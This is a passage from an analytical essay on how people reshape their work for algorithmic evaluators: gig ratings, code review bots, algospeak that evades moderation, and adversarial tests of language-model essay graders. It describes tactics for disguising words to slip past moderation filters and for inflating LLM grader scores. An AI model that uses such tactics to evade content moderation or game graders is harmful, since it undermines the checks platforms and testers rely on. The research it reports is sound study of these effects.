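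Freelancers usually know something about how a platform calculates their scores. Bellesia, Mattarelli and Bertolotti (2022), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, interviewed 66 freelancers on a platform they call GigStars. GigStars tells freelancers that their score drops if they have several long contracts open at once or several past jobs without feedback, but it doesn't tell them by how much. Clients also say privately, on a scale from one to ten, whether they would recommend the freelancer, who never sees the answer.

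A GigStars score becomes visible only after a worker has completed six jobs and had them reviewed. Newcomers have as much reason as anyone to want a good score, but fewer ways to pursue one. Bellesia and colleagues found that workers mostly complied with the platform's rules during this early period. Only later did they begin to adjust their behaviour in different ways, depending on what they thought a score could do for them.

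### Managing the customers who give the stars

Many platforms base workers' scores partly on customers' star ratings, so workers can raise their scores by managing their customers. *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their "Digital Boss"* (Kellogg Insight, 2022) describes how Lindsey Cameron and Hatim Rahman studied this on two platforms. Cameron spent three years as a worker and customer on a ride-hailing platform, and Rahman spent four years as both on a freelance platform. They also interviewed workers and customers, and analysed private messages from the freelance platform.

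Researchers found that workers have the most ways to protect their ratings before a job begins. Some drivers cancel a ride if the passenger seems likely to give a low rating. Some freelancers contact a client first and agree to take the project only if the client promises five stars. Once the work is under way, freelancers may offer a discount for a high rating, or abandon the job and the pay to avoid a low one. After the customer has given the rating, workers can only file a dispute or rate the customer badly in return, and neither is likely to change the score.

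Some freelancers also ask a client they trust to split one project into several contracts, so that the client can rate them several times. Suppose a freelancer has five ratings that average 4.4, and a loyal client will give five stars. If the score is a simple average, one contract raises it to 4.5, while four contracts for the same project raise it to about 4.67. Real formulas are more complicated, but GigStars' warning about long open contracts gives freelancers another reason to divide their work. These freelancers are restructuring their work to game the score, since the client gets the same website or translation either way.

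Cancelling rides does more harm. A passenger whom the driver has misjudged has to wait for another car, and the cancelled ride leaves no rating to record the delay. The remaining ratings come from passengers whom drivers expected to be easy. If enough drivers did this, the average rating would rise while service to some passengers got worse, as the argument about unread quality predicts. Cameron and Rahman's interviews can establish that drivers cancel to avoid passengers they expect to be difficult, but counting the affected passengers would require the platform's records.

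Other responses benefit the customer, at least in the short run, at the freelancer's expense. Bellesia and colleagues cite research in which freelancers lowered their hourly rates or did extra work for free to secure good ratings.

Workers use all these tactics on people. The software matters because it turns customers' star ratings into decisions about who gets seen, who gets incentives and who keeps working. Workers would use the same tactics at an agency run entirely by humans if it dropped anyone whose average rating fell too low.

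### Loopholes that close

Companies can also block the workarounds that workers have found. On a typical food-delivery platform, an algorithm offers each order to a nearby courier, who has a short time to accept or reject it. The platform tracks the courier's location and delivery time. Earlier studies found couriers using fake GPS devices to hide that they were outside their assigned zone, and swapping phones or accounts to muddle their performance data.

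Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, studied such tactics from the managers' perspective. They conducted 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for 10 food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described a cycle in which they notice a tactic, decide what it means and then act on it, sometimes by changing the system. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that when couriers exploit a gap in the system, they unwittingly help the platform close it and may end up with less freedom.

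Pearson's cycle of new templates and updated detectors looks much the same. But managers can only describe the tactics they have noticed. These interviews don't include couriers whose methods still work, so the managers may overestimate how much the room for such tactics is shrinking.

In the University of Göttingen's *When the algorithm becomes the boss*, Martin Adam, a co-author of a study of ride-hailing drivers, says that drivers find a loophole, the platform closes it, and they look for another. He expects complaints and collective protest to have more lasting effects if they change the platform's rules or the law.

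Adam and colleagues found that drivers' ability to resist depends on their resources. Some drivers understand the algorithm better than others, some can switch between platforms, and some have the contacts or documents they need to challenge a decision. A driver who follows every instruction may have none of these resources. A drivers' group collaborated on the study, so the participants may have been better organised than most drivers.

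This shows a weakness in the third premise, which assumes that workers with more at stake also have more room to act. A driver who relies on one platform to pay the rent has more to lose from a low score than someone who drives only at weekends, but is less able to turn down rides or leave. If employers see no gaming among their most dependent workers, they can't conclude that those workers are content with the system or that it measures them well.

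### The employers' case

Amazon needs much of this recording to run its warehouses, because it promises same-day and next-day delivery and has to know where millions of items are. One worker pointed out that the computer has to track a packer's work anyway. The same scans can settle disputes, since an internal app lists everyone who has put items into a tote or taken them out.

Monitoring also catches real misconduct. Some Amazon workers used fake GPS apps to clock in remotely, then arrived late or left early. One interviewee said the company immediately fired friends of hers after catching them in the break room while they were clocked in. Honest colleagues have an interest in this enforcement because they end up with the long routes that other pickers avoid. Monitoring can also protect the people it tracks. Cheon and Erickson cite research in which it made women doing gig work feel safer.

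Employers can also point to higher output, since people do respond when pay depends on a recorded number. But the quantity bonus in the Fujian factories raised defects as well as output, and only secret inspections showed how much defects had risen. A warehouse manager who looks only at scan rates has no such check. The printed barcodes and repeated scans also raise the rate, so a higher rate is weak evidence that tracking has made anyone more productive.

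A fair test would use outcomes that workers can't create just by scanning, such as orders shipped per hour of labour, wrong items sent to customers, and injuries. A company with many warehouses could introduce a new tracking system at some randomly chosen sites a few months before the others. It could also let managers correct records freely at half of those early sites and restrict corrections at the rest. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees thought that a manager's willingness to listen mattered a great deal, and the comparison would show how much it affected customers' orders.

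## Automated gatekeeping: how code review bots change contributions to software

Software development is a hard case for the fourth premise, that effort the system can read crowds out other effort. Unlike scanning a printed barcode, which does nothing for a customer, tidying code or adding tests to satisfy a review bot may also make the software more reliable. If so, k in the small model of effort would be negative, because each kind of effort makes the other easier.

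Developers who share code usually propose changes to it through a pull request, which contains the edited lines and a description of them. Others can comment on it before a maintainer, who has authority over the project, merges the change into the shared code or rejects it. On GitHub, a site that hosts many such projects, software now comments on pull requests too.

### What the bots read

A rule-based review bot applies a fixed measurement. Codecov and Coveralls, for example, report test coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its automated tests. Coverage is a proxy for good testing, and a developer can easily game it. Suppose an online shop gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more. A test that runs this rule on a £60 order but never checks the result gives the rule full coverage, and it will still pass if someone later breaks the rule.

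A language-model code reviewer is a program that sends a model the difference between the old code and the new, along with instructions, then posts the model's answer as one or more comments. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined 16 such tools. The most popular one used a short, generic prompt that asked for a brief review. An early tool from the company CodeRabbit used a prompt of more than 400 words that told the model to avoid generalities. Eleven of the 16 also gave the model context, such as the pull request's title or description.

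### Before and after a coverage bot

In *Quality Gatekeepers*, Wessel and colleagues (2021) studied 1,194 open-source projects that had adopted a review bot, either Codecov or Coveralls in all but four cases. They used a regression discontinuity design. For each measure, such as the number of pull requests merged per month, they fitted one trend line to the 12 months before the bot's first comment and another to the 12 months after, leaving out the 30 days around that comment. They took a jump between the two lines, or a change in slope, as the estimated effect of the bot.

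The regression coefficients translate into these rough percentages:

| Measure | Jump when the bot arrived | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per month | +10% | Rose faster than before |
| Pull requests rejected per month | −15% | Fell faster than before |
| Human comments per merged pull request | +2% | Fell by about 0.2% a month against the old trend |
| Sets of edits (commits) per merged pull request | +15% | No clear change |
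| Time taken to merge | +29% | No clear change |
| Time taken to reject | No clear jump | Began to fall |

Wessel and colleagues conclude that developers commented less on merged pull requests, but the effect is tiny. Comments rose slightly at first, and the later decline took about a year to cancel that rise.

The estimates are right only if nothing else important changed when the bot arrived. But each project chose when to install its bot, and a team that had just decided to take testing seriously might add a coverage bot, write new rules for contributors and recruit another maintainer in the same month. The effects of all these changes would then be attributed to the bot. The researchers excluded projects that used several known bots, but they had no comparison group of similar projects without a bot. Their estimate for merged pull requests also holds the number of comments and commits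 fixed, although the bot may have changed both. Adjusting for caption length caused the same problem in the experiment on writing for ChatGPT.

Projects may have merged more code because contributors sent in better proposals, or because maintainers checked them less. Wessel and colleagues told 12 developers who had used these bots about the results and asked them to suggest reasons. One said that contributors add a test because they know the project won't accept the change without it. Another thought developers might be getting "a bit overdependent on bots". Both could be right, but their answers are weak evidence because they were explaining results they had just heard.

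### Which comments developers act on

A project can make a coverage target a condition for merging, but developers can usually ignore a language model's comments, and they mostly do. Sun and colleagues compared comments from four AI tools with comments from human reviewers in the same projects. Developers acted on 60 percent of the human comments and, depending on the tool, 0.9 to 19.2 percent of the AI comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in 300 projects, where developers adopted 56.5 percent of the edits that human reviewers suggested and 16.6 percent of those from AI agents.

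The gap probably overstates how much worse the AI's advice was, because a human reviewer may be able to block the change and the AI usually can't. It also suggests developers have less reason to write for an AI reviewer than for a coverage bot that can fail their work.

Developers acted more often on AI comments attached to particular lines than on comments about a whole file. Sun and colleagues excluded comments too vague to act on and found that developers followed 23.2 percent of AI comments that were mostly code, but only 4.2 percent of those with no code. Developers also followed 16.1 percent of comments on changes by people with up to 124 earlier commits to the project, compared with 3.3 percent for people with more than about 1,000. Some of this may reflect differences between the tools, since developers acted most often on comments from CodeRabbit, which also attached its comments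 to particular lines.

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how developers replied to CodeRabbit's code review comments. They collected 31,073 comment-reply pairs from 239 projects, sorted 297 by hand and had a language model sort the rest. Developers accepted 36.4 percent of the comments, referred 7.3 percent to colleagues for discussion and rejected 56.3 percent. The accepted share grew by about half a percentage point a month over two years.

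The 36.4 percent figure covers only comments that developers replied to, so it doesn't measure how often they acted on CodeRabbit's comments overall. About 91 percent of the 332,693 comments CodeRabbit posted in these projects got no reply. Developers may have fixed some of those problems without answering, and may never have read other comments. The share of rejections is also uncertain, because the instructions for sorting replies counted every reply as a rejection unless the developer intended to act or tagged a colleague. A developer who asked the bot a question could therefore count as rejecting its advice.

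| Reason for rejection | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 43.3% | A warning about an endless loop that the server already prevented |
| Deliberate compromise | 23.7% | A request for error handling in an early prototype |
| Personal preference | 18.3% | A shorter version of tests that the developer found readable enough |
| Outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% | A styling concern in a change meant to reorganise one component |
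| Already dealt with | 4.7% | Advice to open a ticket that already existed |

Developers accepted comments about whether the code worked about as often as comments about how easy it would be to maintain (36.5 percent and 35.8 percent). They rejected many comments because of facts that weren't in the code, such as a decision to build a quick prototype first, so an evaluator that reads only the code can mistake a deliberate shortcut for an error.

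Zhong and colleagues found that code grew more in size and complexity when developers adopted an AI agent's suggestion than when they adopted a person's. This could mean that developers were adding unnecessary code because the agent suggested it. But necessary error handling also makes a program longer, so growth alone doesn't show that the code got worse.

### Writing differently in advance

Developers may change code after a bot comments on it, or write it differently from the start because they know a bot will review it. Studies of bot comments largely miss the second response. A developer who has learned what the bot flags will fix it before submitting the code, leaving no comment to study.

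The best evidence on anticipation comes from Google. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) studied a rule-based system that plants small errors, called mutants, in copies of the code and checks whether the tests catch them. In the delivery example, the system might change "£50 or more" to "more than £50". The test that checks nothing still passes, and so does one that checks only a £60 order. A test that checks an order of exactly £50 fails, which catches the mutant. When no test catches a mutant, the system shows it to the code's author and reviewers, with at most seven per file.

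The study covered almost 15 million mutants over six years. The more often reviews of a file had included uncaught mutants, the more test code developers changed along with that file. The rank correlation was 0.9, where 1 would mean that the average amount of changed test code rose at every step. Files whose developers saw only coverage results showed no such rise. Over time, the tests also caught a larger share of new mutants, and reviewers asked developers to deal with fewer of the uncaught ones.

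Petrović and colleagues found no sign that developers gamed this system by writing the smallest test that would catch each mutant. The tests usually caught other possible mutants on the same line too, even though the system had never shown those mutants to anyone.

The tests probably also prevent real mistakes. The researchers examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google had fixed. For 70 percent of them, the system would have reported at least one uncaught mutant in the faulty code, and the tests added with the fix caught that mutant. Existing tests already ran that code, so better coverage would not have helped.

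In this case, restructuring improves the work. A test records what a developer expects of the code in a form that software can check, and it keeps protecting the code when other people edit it. Mutation testing also fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's advice to use a feature that good work improves and the existing tricks don't, since an empty test raises coverage but catches no mutants that change a result. Google's design probably helps too, because developers see particular gaps instead of a score to raise, and human reviewers can reject a test that adds nothing.

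It is less certain how much of the improvement came from anticipation. Projects chose whether to use the system, so developers on those that did may already have been more interested in testing. Petrović and colleagues checked whether larger changes could explain the extra tests and found this very unlikely. But a test written last year can still catch a mutant today, so a higher catch rate doesn't prove that developers now write better tests before the system prompts them. The tests in the first version of each change would be more direct evidence, because developers write them before they see any mutants for that change.

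Outside Google, there is little evidence that developers change their work in anticipation of AI review. Sun, Zhong, Lin and their colleagues did not compare the first drafts people submitted before and after their project adopted an AI reviewer. Their studies therefore can't show whether developers have begun to submit smaller changes, add tests that check little or write documentation for AI readers. Writing for AI readers would make sense where a tool sends the model the pull request's description. A developer could say there that missing error handling is deliberate, and so avoid a pointless comment. Human reviewers would probably find the note useful too.

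### Presentation and human reviewers

A good description might also persuade a human reviewer, whatever the quality of the code. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five AI coding agents, which are programs that write and submit code themselves. Only OpenAI Codex often organised its descriptions with headings and lists. Projects merged 82.6 percent of its pull requests, compared with 43.0 percent of those from GitHub Copilot, which wrote long descriptions with many blocks of code.

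But Codex also made smaller changes, and people may have given the agents different kinds of tasks. Half of its pull requests received a final decision within about 70 seconds of being opened. That is hardly enough time to read the description and the code, so many users may have checked the work beforehand. Cursor, another agent, wrote mostly plain text and drew the highest share of negative comments, yet it had the second-highest merge rate, at 65.2 percent. Watanabe and colleagues found that better-structured pull requests got faster responses, but they warn that this may reflect simpler changes or better code. The study gives little reason to think that headings and lists get bad code accepted.

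Some developers think polish sways reviewers. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to help analyse articles and forum threads about code review. Some writers said that AI code looks so clean and conventional that experienced reviewers approve it without noticing subtle bugs. Others had become suspicious of AI code and now read every line. These are opinions, sometimes from companies that sell review tools, and they don't show how many bugs got through. The reader of a polished description may also be another AI agent. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) call this closed-loop AI review in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*.

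### Questions about the purpose of a change

Code review spreads knowledge as well as catching faults. In Zhong and colleagues' data, people reviewing other people's code asked about the context of a change or the reasons for it in 31 percent of their opening comments. AI agents suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect in more than 95 percent of their comments. At least 85 percent of conversations started by an AI agent ended after its first comment, while about half of those between people went further.

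The fourth premise could hold for this part of the work. If a team replaces human review with AI review, its code may pass every check even though only its author understands it. Some writers in Agarwal and colleagues' collection fear that junior developers will learn less as a result.

So far, there is little evidence that bots have displaced this kind of conversation. Wessel and colleagues measured a very small fall in comments, and several of the developers they interviewed said bots had taken over routine requests. One recalled that a maintainer always had to point out missing tests until the project adopted a bot to do it. A new contributor loses little when a bot posts that reminder, but would lose more if nobody asked why a change removed a stand-in credential, as a human reviewer did in Zhong and colleagues' data.

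## Evasion: writing that people can read and moderation systems cannot

Moderation software can remove a social media post or show it to fewer people. If a word might count against a post, its author has a reason to write it so that people recognise it and the software doesn't. Developers who write for a review bot, by contrast, want it to understand their code, so an evaluator can make work either more or less legible. People who evade moderation garble the words they think the software reads, whereas the argument about unread quality implies that the harm would fall on the parts it ignores.

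### Algospeak

Algospeak is wording that people change to stop moderation software from removing or hiding their posts. Language Log's *Algospeak* quotes an early definition from a 2022 Washington Post article, which gives "unalive" for "dead" as an example. Other familiar examples are "seggs" for "sex" and "le$bean" for "lesbian". Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) point out in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that algospeak, unlike most codes, is meant to be understood by a broad audience but not by machines. They argue that this limits how much people can disguise their words, because heavier disguise also loses more readers.

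Evasion hides what an evaluator might penalise, whereas gaming gives it more of what it rewards. Evasion can correct a mistake. For example, the word "unalive" may keep up a suicide-prevention video that software would wrongly remove. But the same word could also protect a post that encourages suicide, so we have to look at the post to tell whether evasion did harm.

Some algospeak has become ordinary slang, used even where no moderation software would filter it. The linguist Adam Aleksic told the public broadcaster WILL that a Seattle museum had described Kurt Cobain as having "unalived himself", and that schoolchildren use the word in essays about Hamlet's thoughts of suicide. On TikTok, Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that altered words had spread to posts at little risk of censorship, where people use them to be creative, make a social comment or signal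 their politics. Counting such words would therefore overstate how often people evade moderation.

### Who alters their words, and at what cost

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed 19 creators, people who regularly post videos for an audience. Most said TikTok had penalised them, for example by removing videos or temporarily blocking uploads. A queer creator who used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed sense kept having videos removed as hate speech. Another, who posted about books, replaced the word "murder" with an emoji when discussing fiction.

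Both the creators and the researchers considered these videos harmless, but interviews can't establish why TikTok acted. The researchers found their interviewees by searching TikTok for 70 known algospeak terms, so the study doesn't show how many creators alter their words.

Calhoun and Fawcett call the practice linguistic self-censorship, and found it most often with words about race, gender and sexuality. In an interview with Yates (2024), *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, Calhoun said that people of all backgrounds do it, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. TikTok publishes no statistics showing whether it penalises these groups more often.

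Altering words takes effort. One creator told Klug and colleagues that people spend more time trying to "dodge this little community guidelines bot" than making videos that are "genuine and helpful". The fourth premise describes this trade-off, but the creator's claim is our only evidence of its size.

Altered words can also confuse the audience. The comedian Alex Pearlman began calling Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok took down several of his videos about Epstein in one day. He told BBC News that much of an audience won't know who such a phrase refers to (*The words you can't say on the internet*, 2025). In *We are going to kill "unalive"* (2026), the blogger Anil Dash reports that people born in the twentieth century usually don't know what "unalive" means. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* reports that the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle alters spellings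 to keep its news on TikTok, but avoids euphemisms that only some groups or cultures would recognise. Researchers could measure the confusion by showing viewers either the plain or the altered version of a video and asking them what it was about.

The larger loss may be the posts people never make. *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal American Speech, observes that creators also avoid subjects close to the ones they think are forbidden, just in case.

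### Altered captions in 200,000 film recaps

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured algospeak on a much larger scale, using 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels that retell film plots in Chinese with captioned narration. At least 73 of these channels also operate on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually have many more followers. Zhao therefore thinks the creators wrote their captions mainly with Chinese platforms in mind.

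Creators often alter a word in the caption while the narrator says it normally. In a recap of *The Hobbit*, the letter L replaced the second character of *jingling*, the Chinese word for "elf". They seem to assume that the software checks captions more closely than sound. Viewers who can hear the narrator lose little, but deaf viewers get only the altered word.

Zhao extracted the captions with image-recognition software, then used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to find words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters and infer the originals. Zhao checked the results by hand, going back to the full caption or the video when the meaning was unclear, and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The alteration rate is the share of all uses of the dictionary's words that are altered. If "murder" appears 100 times and six are altered, its rate is 6 percent.

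The count is a lower bound because it leaves out emojis, euphemisms, words that creators split or skipped, and any alteration that Zhao couldn't decode with confidence. An English study that used the same method would count "p0lice" but miss "unalive".

About 80 percent of channels altered at least one word. Zhao reports alterations in 15 percent of videos, although a figure in the appendix implies about 22 percent. Zhao's counts for each topic add up to roughly 90,000 alterations in 3.3 million uses of words that creators sometimes disguise, or 2.7 percent, though 30 percent of channels had alteration rates above 10 percent.

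| Topic | Altered uses | Rate, all videos | Rate, videos with a paid ad | Rate, same channels and days, no ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Blood | 3,495 | 2.4% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Superlatives and absolutes | 10,082 | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

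The last topic covers words such as "most" and "first". China's advertising law bans absolute claims about products, and platforms enforce the ban against merchants. But creators also altered words like "first", "last" and "must" in plot summaries, where a phrase like "the first victim" makes no claim about a product. They seem to have concluded from the advertising rule that these words are risky in any context.

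To explore why creators altered words, Zhao ran 5 percent of the captions through Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators use to look for risky words before posting. The tools' most common reasons for a warning were violent language and the advertising law. But the tools are a poor guide to what these creators believed, because together they flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered in the sample and raised more than 4,000 flags on words that creators had left unchanged.

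Some creators interrupt a recap to read out a paid advertisement. Zhao found that the alteration rate in these videos was 1.3 percentage points lower than in other videos, after adjusting for caption length and differences between channels. For the 189 most often altered words, it was 3.1 points lower. Zhao had expected a higher rate because creators had more to lose in these videos.

Only a few topics, including superlatives and blood, showed the opposite pattern. Zhao suggests that creators with a sponsor take more care over what platforms explicitly warn about and less over the rest. This fits the result for superlatives, which the law restricts in advertisements. But the increase may come from the advertisement's script, which the captions include. Only 498 videos contained an advertisement, and Zhao reports no significance tests for the separate topics. Channels also did not detectably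 change their habits after their first advertisement.

Zhao can't explain why creators relaxed on the other topics, but sponsors may want captions that are easy to read. The result still counts against a simple version of the third premise, in which people with more at stake always adapt more.

Film recaps probably contain more algospeak than most videos. They are full of violence and sex, and many retell films that have no licence in China, so their creators have extra reasons to be careful. State censorship also makes the result harder to interpret, because Chinese internet users were already disguising words to get past keyword censorship before recommendation algorithms became common. Readers can't tell from a caption whether its creator feared the platform's software or the government.

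Zhao's dictionary contains hardly any terms for Xi Jinping or LGBTQ subjects. Zhao suspects that creators avoid these subjects altogether because the penalties could be severe. So a subject may have few terms either because creators feel safe discussing it openly or because they are afraid to mention it at all.

### Beliefs and enforced rules

Zhao argues that users' beliefs about moderation shape algospeak more than the moderation itself does. The main evidence is that creators keep altering words that Douyin says they may use. Liang Li, a vice-president of Douyin, said that its word restrictions apply only to e-commerce and dismissed circulating lists of "sensitive words" as rumours. Douyin also claims that it can moderate sensitive words even when people alter them. If both statements are true, creators don't need to alter their captions, and doing so wouldn't evade moderation.

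Zhao must be right that creators act on lay beliefs about the rules, since they can't see the rules themselves. Job applicants do the same when they play up their analytical side for an AI. But Zhao's data can't establish the stronger claim that real enforcement has little influence on these beliefs, because the study measured neither what the creators believed nor which videos Douyin suppressed. Creators may ignore Douyin's assurances because they distrust the company, or because they have seen it penalise people for using these words.

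Creators don't need to be sure a rule exists to act on it. Suppose that altering a word confuses 1 percent of a video's viewers but reliably prevents suppression, which would lose the video 90 percent of them. Altering the word is then worthwhile whenever the chance of suppression is above about 1.1 percent (0.01 / 0.9). A creator who thinks the rule is probably a myth could sensibly alter the word anyway, so widespread algospeak is weak evidence even of what creators believe.

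People who always write "unalive" never learn what would have happened if they had written "dead", so the habit also makes their belief hard to correct. Dash suggests that the penalty for saying "dead" may exist only in people's perception, and that nobody is willing to find out. A few of the creators Klug and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

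### Telling a false belief from a correct guess

YouTube, Meta and TikTok told BBC News that they don't suppress posts for using particular words. But users who suspected hidden rules have sometimes been right. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by people who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok said this was a blunt attempt to prevent bullying and was no longer in use. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) cites research by Ryan and co-authors that found TikTok suppressed LGBTQ-related hashtags in more than eight languages.

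In another case, protesters used a code word to avoid censorship that probably wasn't happening. In August 2025, Americans protesting against immigration raids posted videos of a "music festival" in Los Angeles because they expected platforms to hide news of the protests. Aleksic found no evidence of such suppression. According to BBC News, he thinks the code word made the videos popular because viewers enjoyed being in on the joke. People then noticed that the "festival" videos did better than ordinary protest videos and took this as proof of censorship.

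Falling view counts are the usual evidence for a shadow ban, in which a platform quietly shows someone's posts to fewer people. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites an American survey in which 44 percent of people who thought they had been shadow banned pointed to a drop in views, likes or similar figures. Ibrahim and Girmay tracked 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026 to see whether TikTok was suppressing one side of three disputes.

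Ibrahim and Girmay found no gap in reach between the two sides when they gave each account a single value. When they treated all 556,946 hourly readings as independent, one side seemed to reach fewer people, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was less than 1 in 10^140. But a hundred readings of one video mostly repeat the same information. That side also had larger accounts, which affects a measure based on views per follower, and in the Israel/Palestine dispute it posted mostly in Arabic.

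These results make it unlikely that the accounts studied were suppressed on a large scale because of their political side, at least on Trump and Israel/Palestine. Too few videos dealt with the third dispute to draw a conclusion about it. The results don't rule out the demotion of individual posts, and the study didn't test particular words.

A test of one word would need many accounts posting otherwise identical videos, randomly assigned either the plain word or its substitute. It should compare how many people the platform offered each video to, as well as views, because views also depend on whether an odd word attracts or puts off an audience. Only the platform has those records. If it offered the plain version to fewer people, creators would have guessed a secret rule correctly, whatever the company had said. If it offered both versions equally often, their belief in the rule would be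 false for that word at that time.

### Why platforms keep the criteria secret

Platforms say that publishing their criteria would help spammers and scammers, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. EFF calls this a weird argument, because a good security system works even if attackers understand it.

The comparison with security is weaker than EFF suggests. A lock's design can be public because each owner has a secret key, but a content filter has no separate key, so anyone who knows exactly what triggers it also knows what to avoid. Pearson's experience with essay templates supports the platforms' position, since candidates moved to new templates whenever the company updated its detector.

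Some evidence suggests that people adapt less when they don't notice a filter. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes a Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and co-authors. The researchers found that people became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed one and told them, but found no significant effect when Facebook filtered a comment without telling them. The drop after removal could mean that people became more civil, but if software judged the later comments, insults disguised well enough to evade it would also count as an improvement.

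Grüning and Katsaros ran two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. Even a filter that cut views of offensive posts by 95 percent did not significantly change what people posted. But the researchers randomly assigned people to see a filtered or an unfiltered feed, so the trials provide little evidence about how people respond when a platform hides their own posts.

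Filtering is also harder to keep secret on TikTok, where creators watch their view counts because their income depends on them. Once they suspect a filter, they have to guess what triggers it, and people with nothing to hide start disguising ordinary words. Secrecy may well burden honest users more than the people it is meant to stop, because a spammer with dozens of disposable accounts can learn by trial and error what gets through, while a creator who earns a living from one account can't risk many experiments.

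Platforms could state plainly which subjects they restrict, tell authors when and why they limit a post, and still keep the workings of the detector private. TikTok, Meta and YouTube say they already notify users when they remove or suppress a post. Outside auditors with access to the platforms' records could check this claim. Creators who could rely on such notices would have less reason to write "unalive" as a precaution, and spammers would learn little from the notices that they hadn't already learned from a few blocked posts.

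## Whether more capable or more secretive evaluators stop the reshaping

People reshape their work because an evaluator reads only part of it and they know or guess which part. Designers could respond by building an evaluator that reads more, or by hiding what it reads.

Recent tests support much of the claim that more capable evaluators resist tricks, but it doesn't follow that people can raise their scores only by doing better work. Programs like e-rater reward nonsense because they measure features such as word length. The argument for a more capable evaluator is that a large language model responds to what a text means, so nonsense, padding and irrelevant answers should earn nothing.

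### Padding, repetition and off-topic answers

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested a scorer for short answers about handling difficult situations, such as two friends clashing over a group project. Language models from the GPT-5 family check each answer for relevant behaviour, such as suggesting a way to settle the conflict, and a regression combines the results into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 real answers and rescored them.

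| Change to the answers | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| Add a summary of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |
| Submit the answer to another question about the same skill | 54 | 2.38 |
| Submit the answer to a question about a different skill | 54 | 1.69 |

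Repetition, the most successful trick against e-rater in 2001, lowered the score in Walsh and Ivan's system. But in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) found that DeBERTa, a smaller language model they trained to score essays, was highly susceptible to duplicated text. According to Walsh and Ivan, duplication changed its scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. A model trained to imitate human grades can probably learn to reward length, since longer essays tend to get better grades. Walsh and Ivan's system instead checks for listed behaviours, and a second copy of an answer adds none.

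Prepared material still earned some points. An answer to a different question about the same skill kept about two thirds of its points above the minimum (1.38 of 2.11), so a student who memorised one good general answer about collaboration might do passably on any question about it. The stock sentence added only 0.17 points, but the researchers didn't test several such sentences together. The researchers also made the changes to the answers themselves, whereas coached candidates can keep trying until something works. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test.

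Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, gave more than 5,000 essays to general-purpose GPT and Llama models that had no special training in grading. The models tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than human raters did, and longer essays with minor spelling or grammar errors lower. A student facing such a grader would gain less from padding and more from proofreading, which a chatbot can do in seconds.

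### When a language model writes the essay

ETS has measured what happens when the writer is a chatbot too. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models write 2,000 essays on two GRE topics. E-rater scored them all, and so did expert human raters who didn't know that AI had written any of them. These are the average scores for five of the models, on a scale from 0 to 6:

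| Model | Human raters | E-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | +0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

The human raters considered the best of these essays competent or better, so e-rater wasn't always rewarding bad writing. But it gave a respectable 4 to essays by the oldest Llama model, most of which the human raters scored 1 or 2.

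Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains why e-rater overrated the essays. In human writing, good language usually goes with good reasoning, but AI-written essays did better than human ones on the language features even when their arguments were thin. Hao, a research director at ETS, says the findings show that AI has changed the assumptions behind e-rater, not that e-rater is flawed. Either way, anyone using its scores on unsupervised work faces the same problem. A proxy such as good language can stop working when writers' tools change, even if no writer is trying to fool the grader.

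A language-model grader might notice the thin arguments. It may also favour text like its own, as a study of hiring suggests.

### When a language model judges CVs

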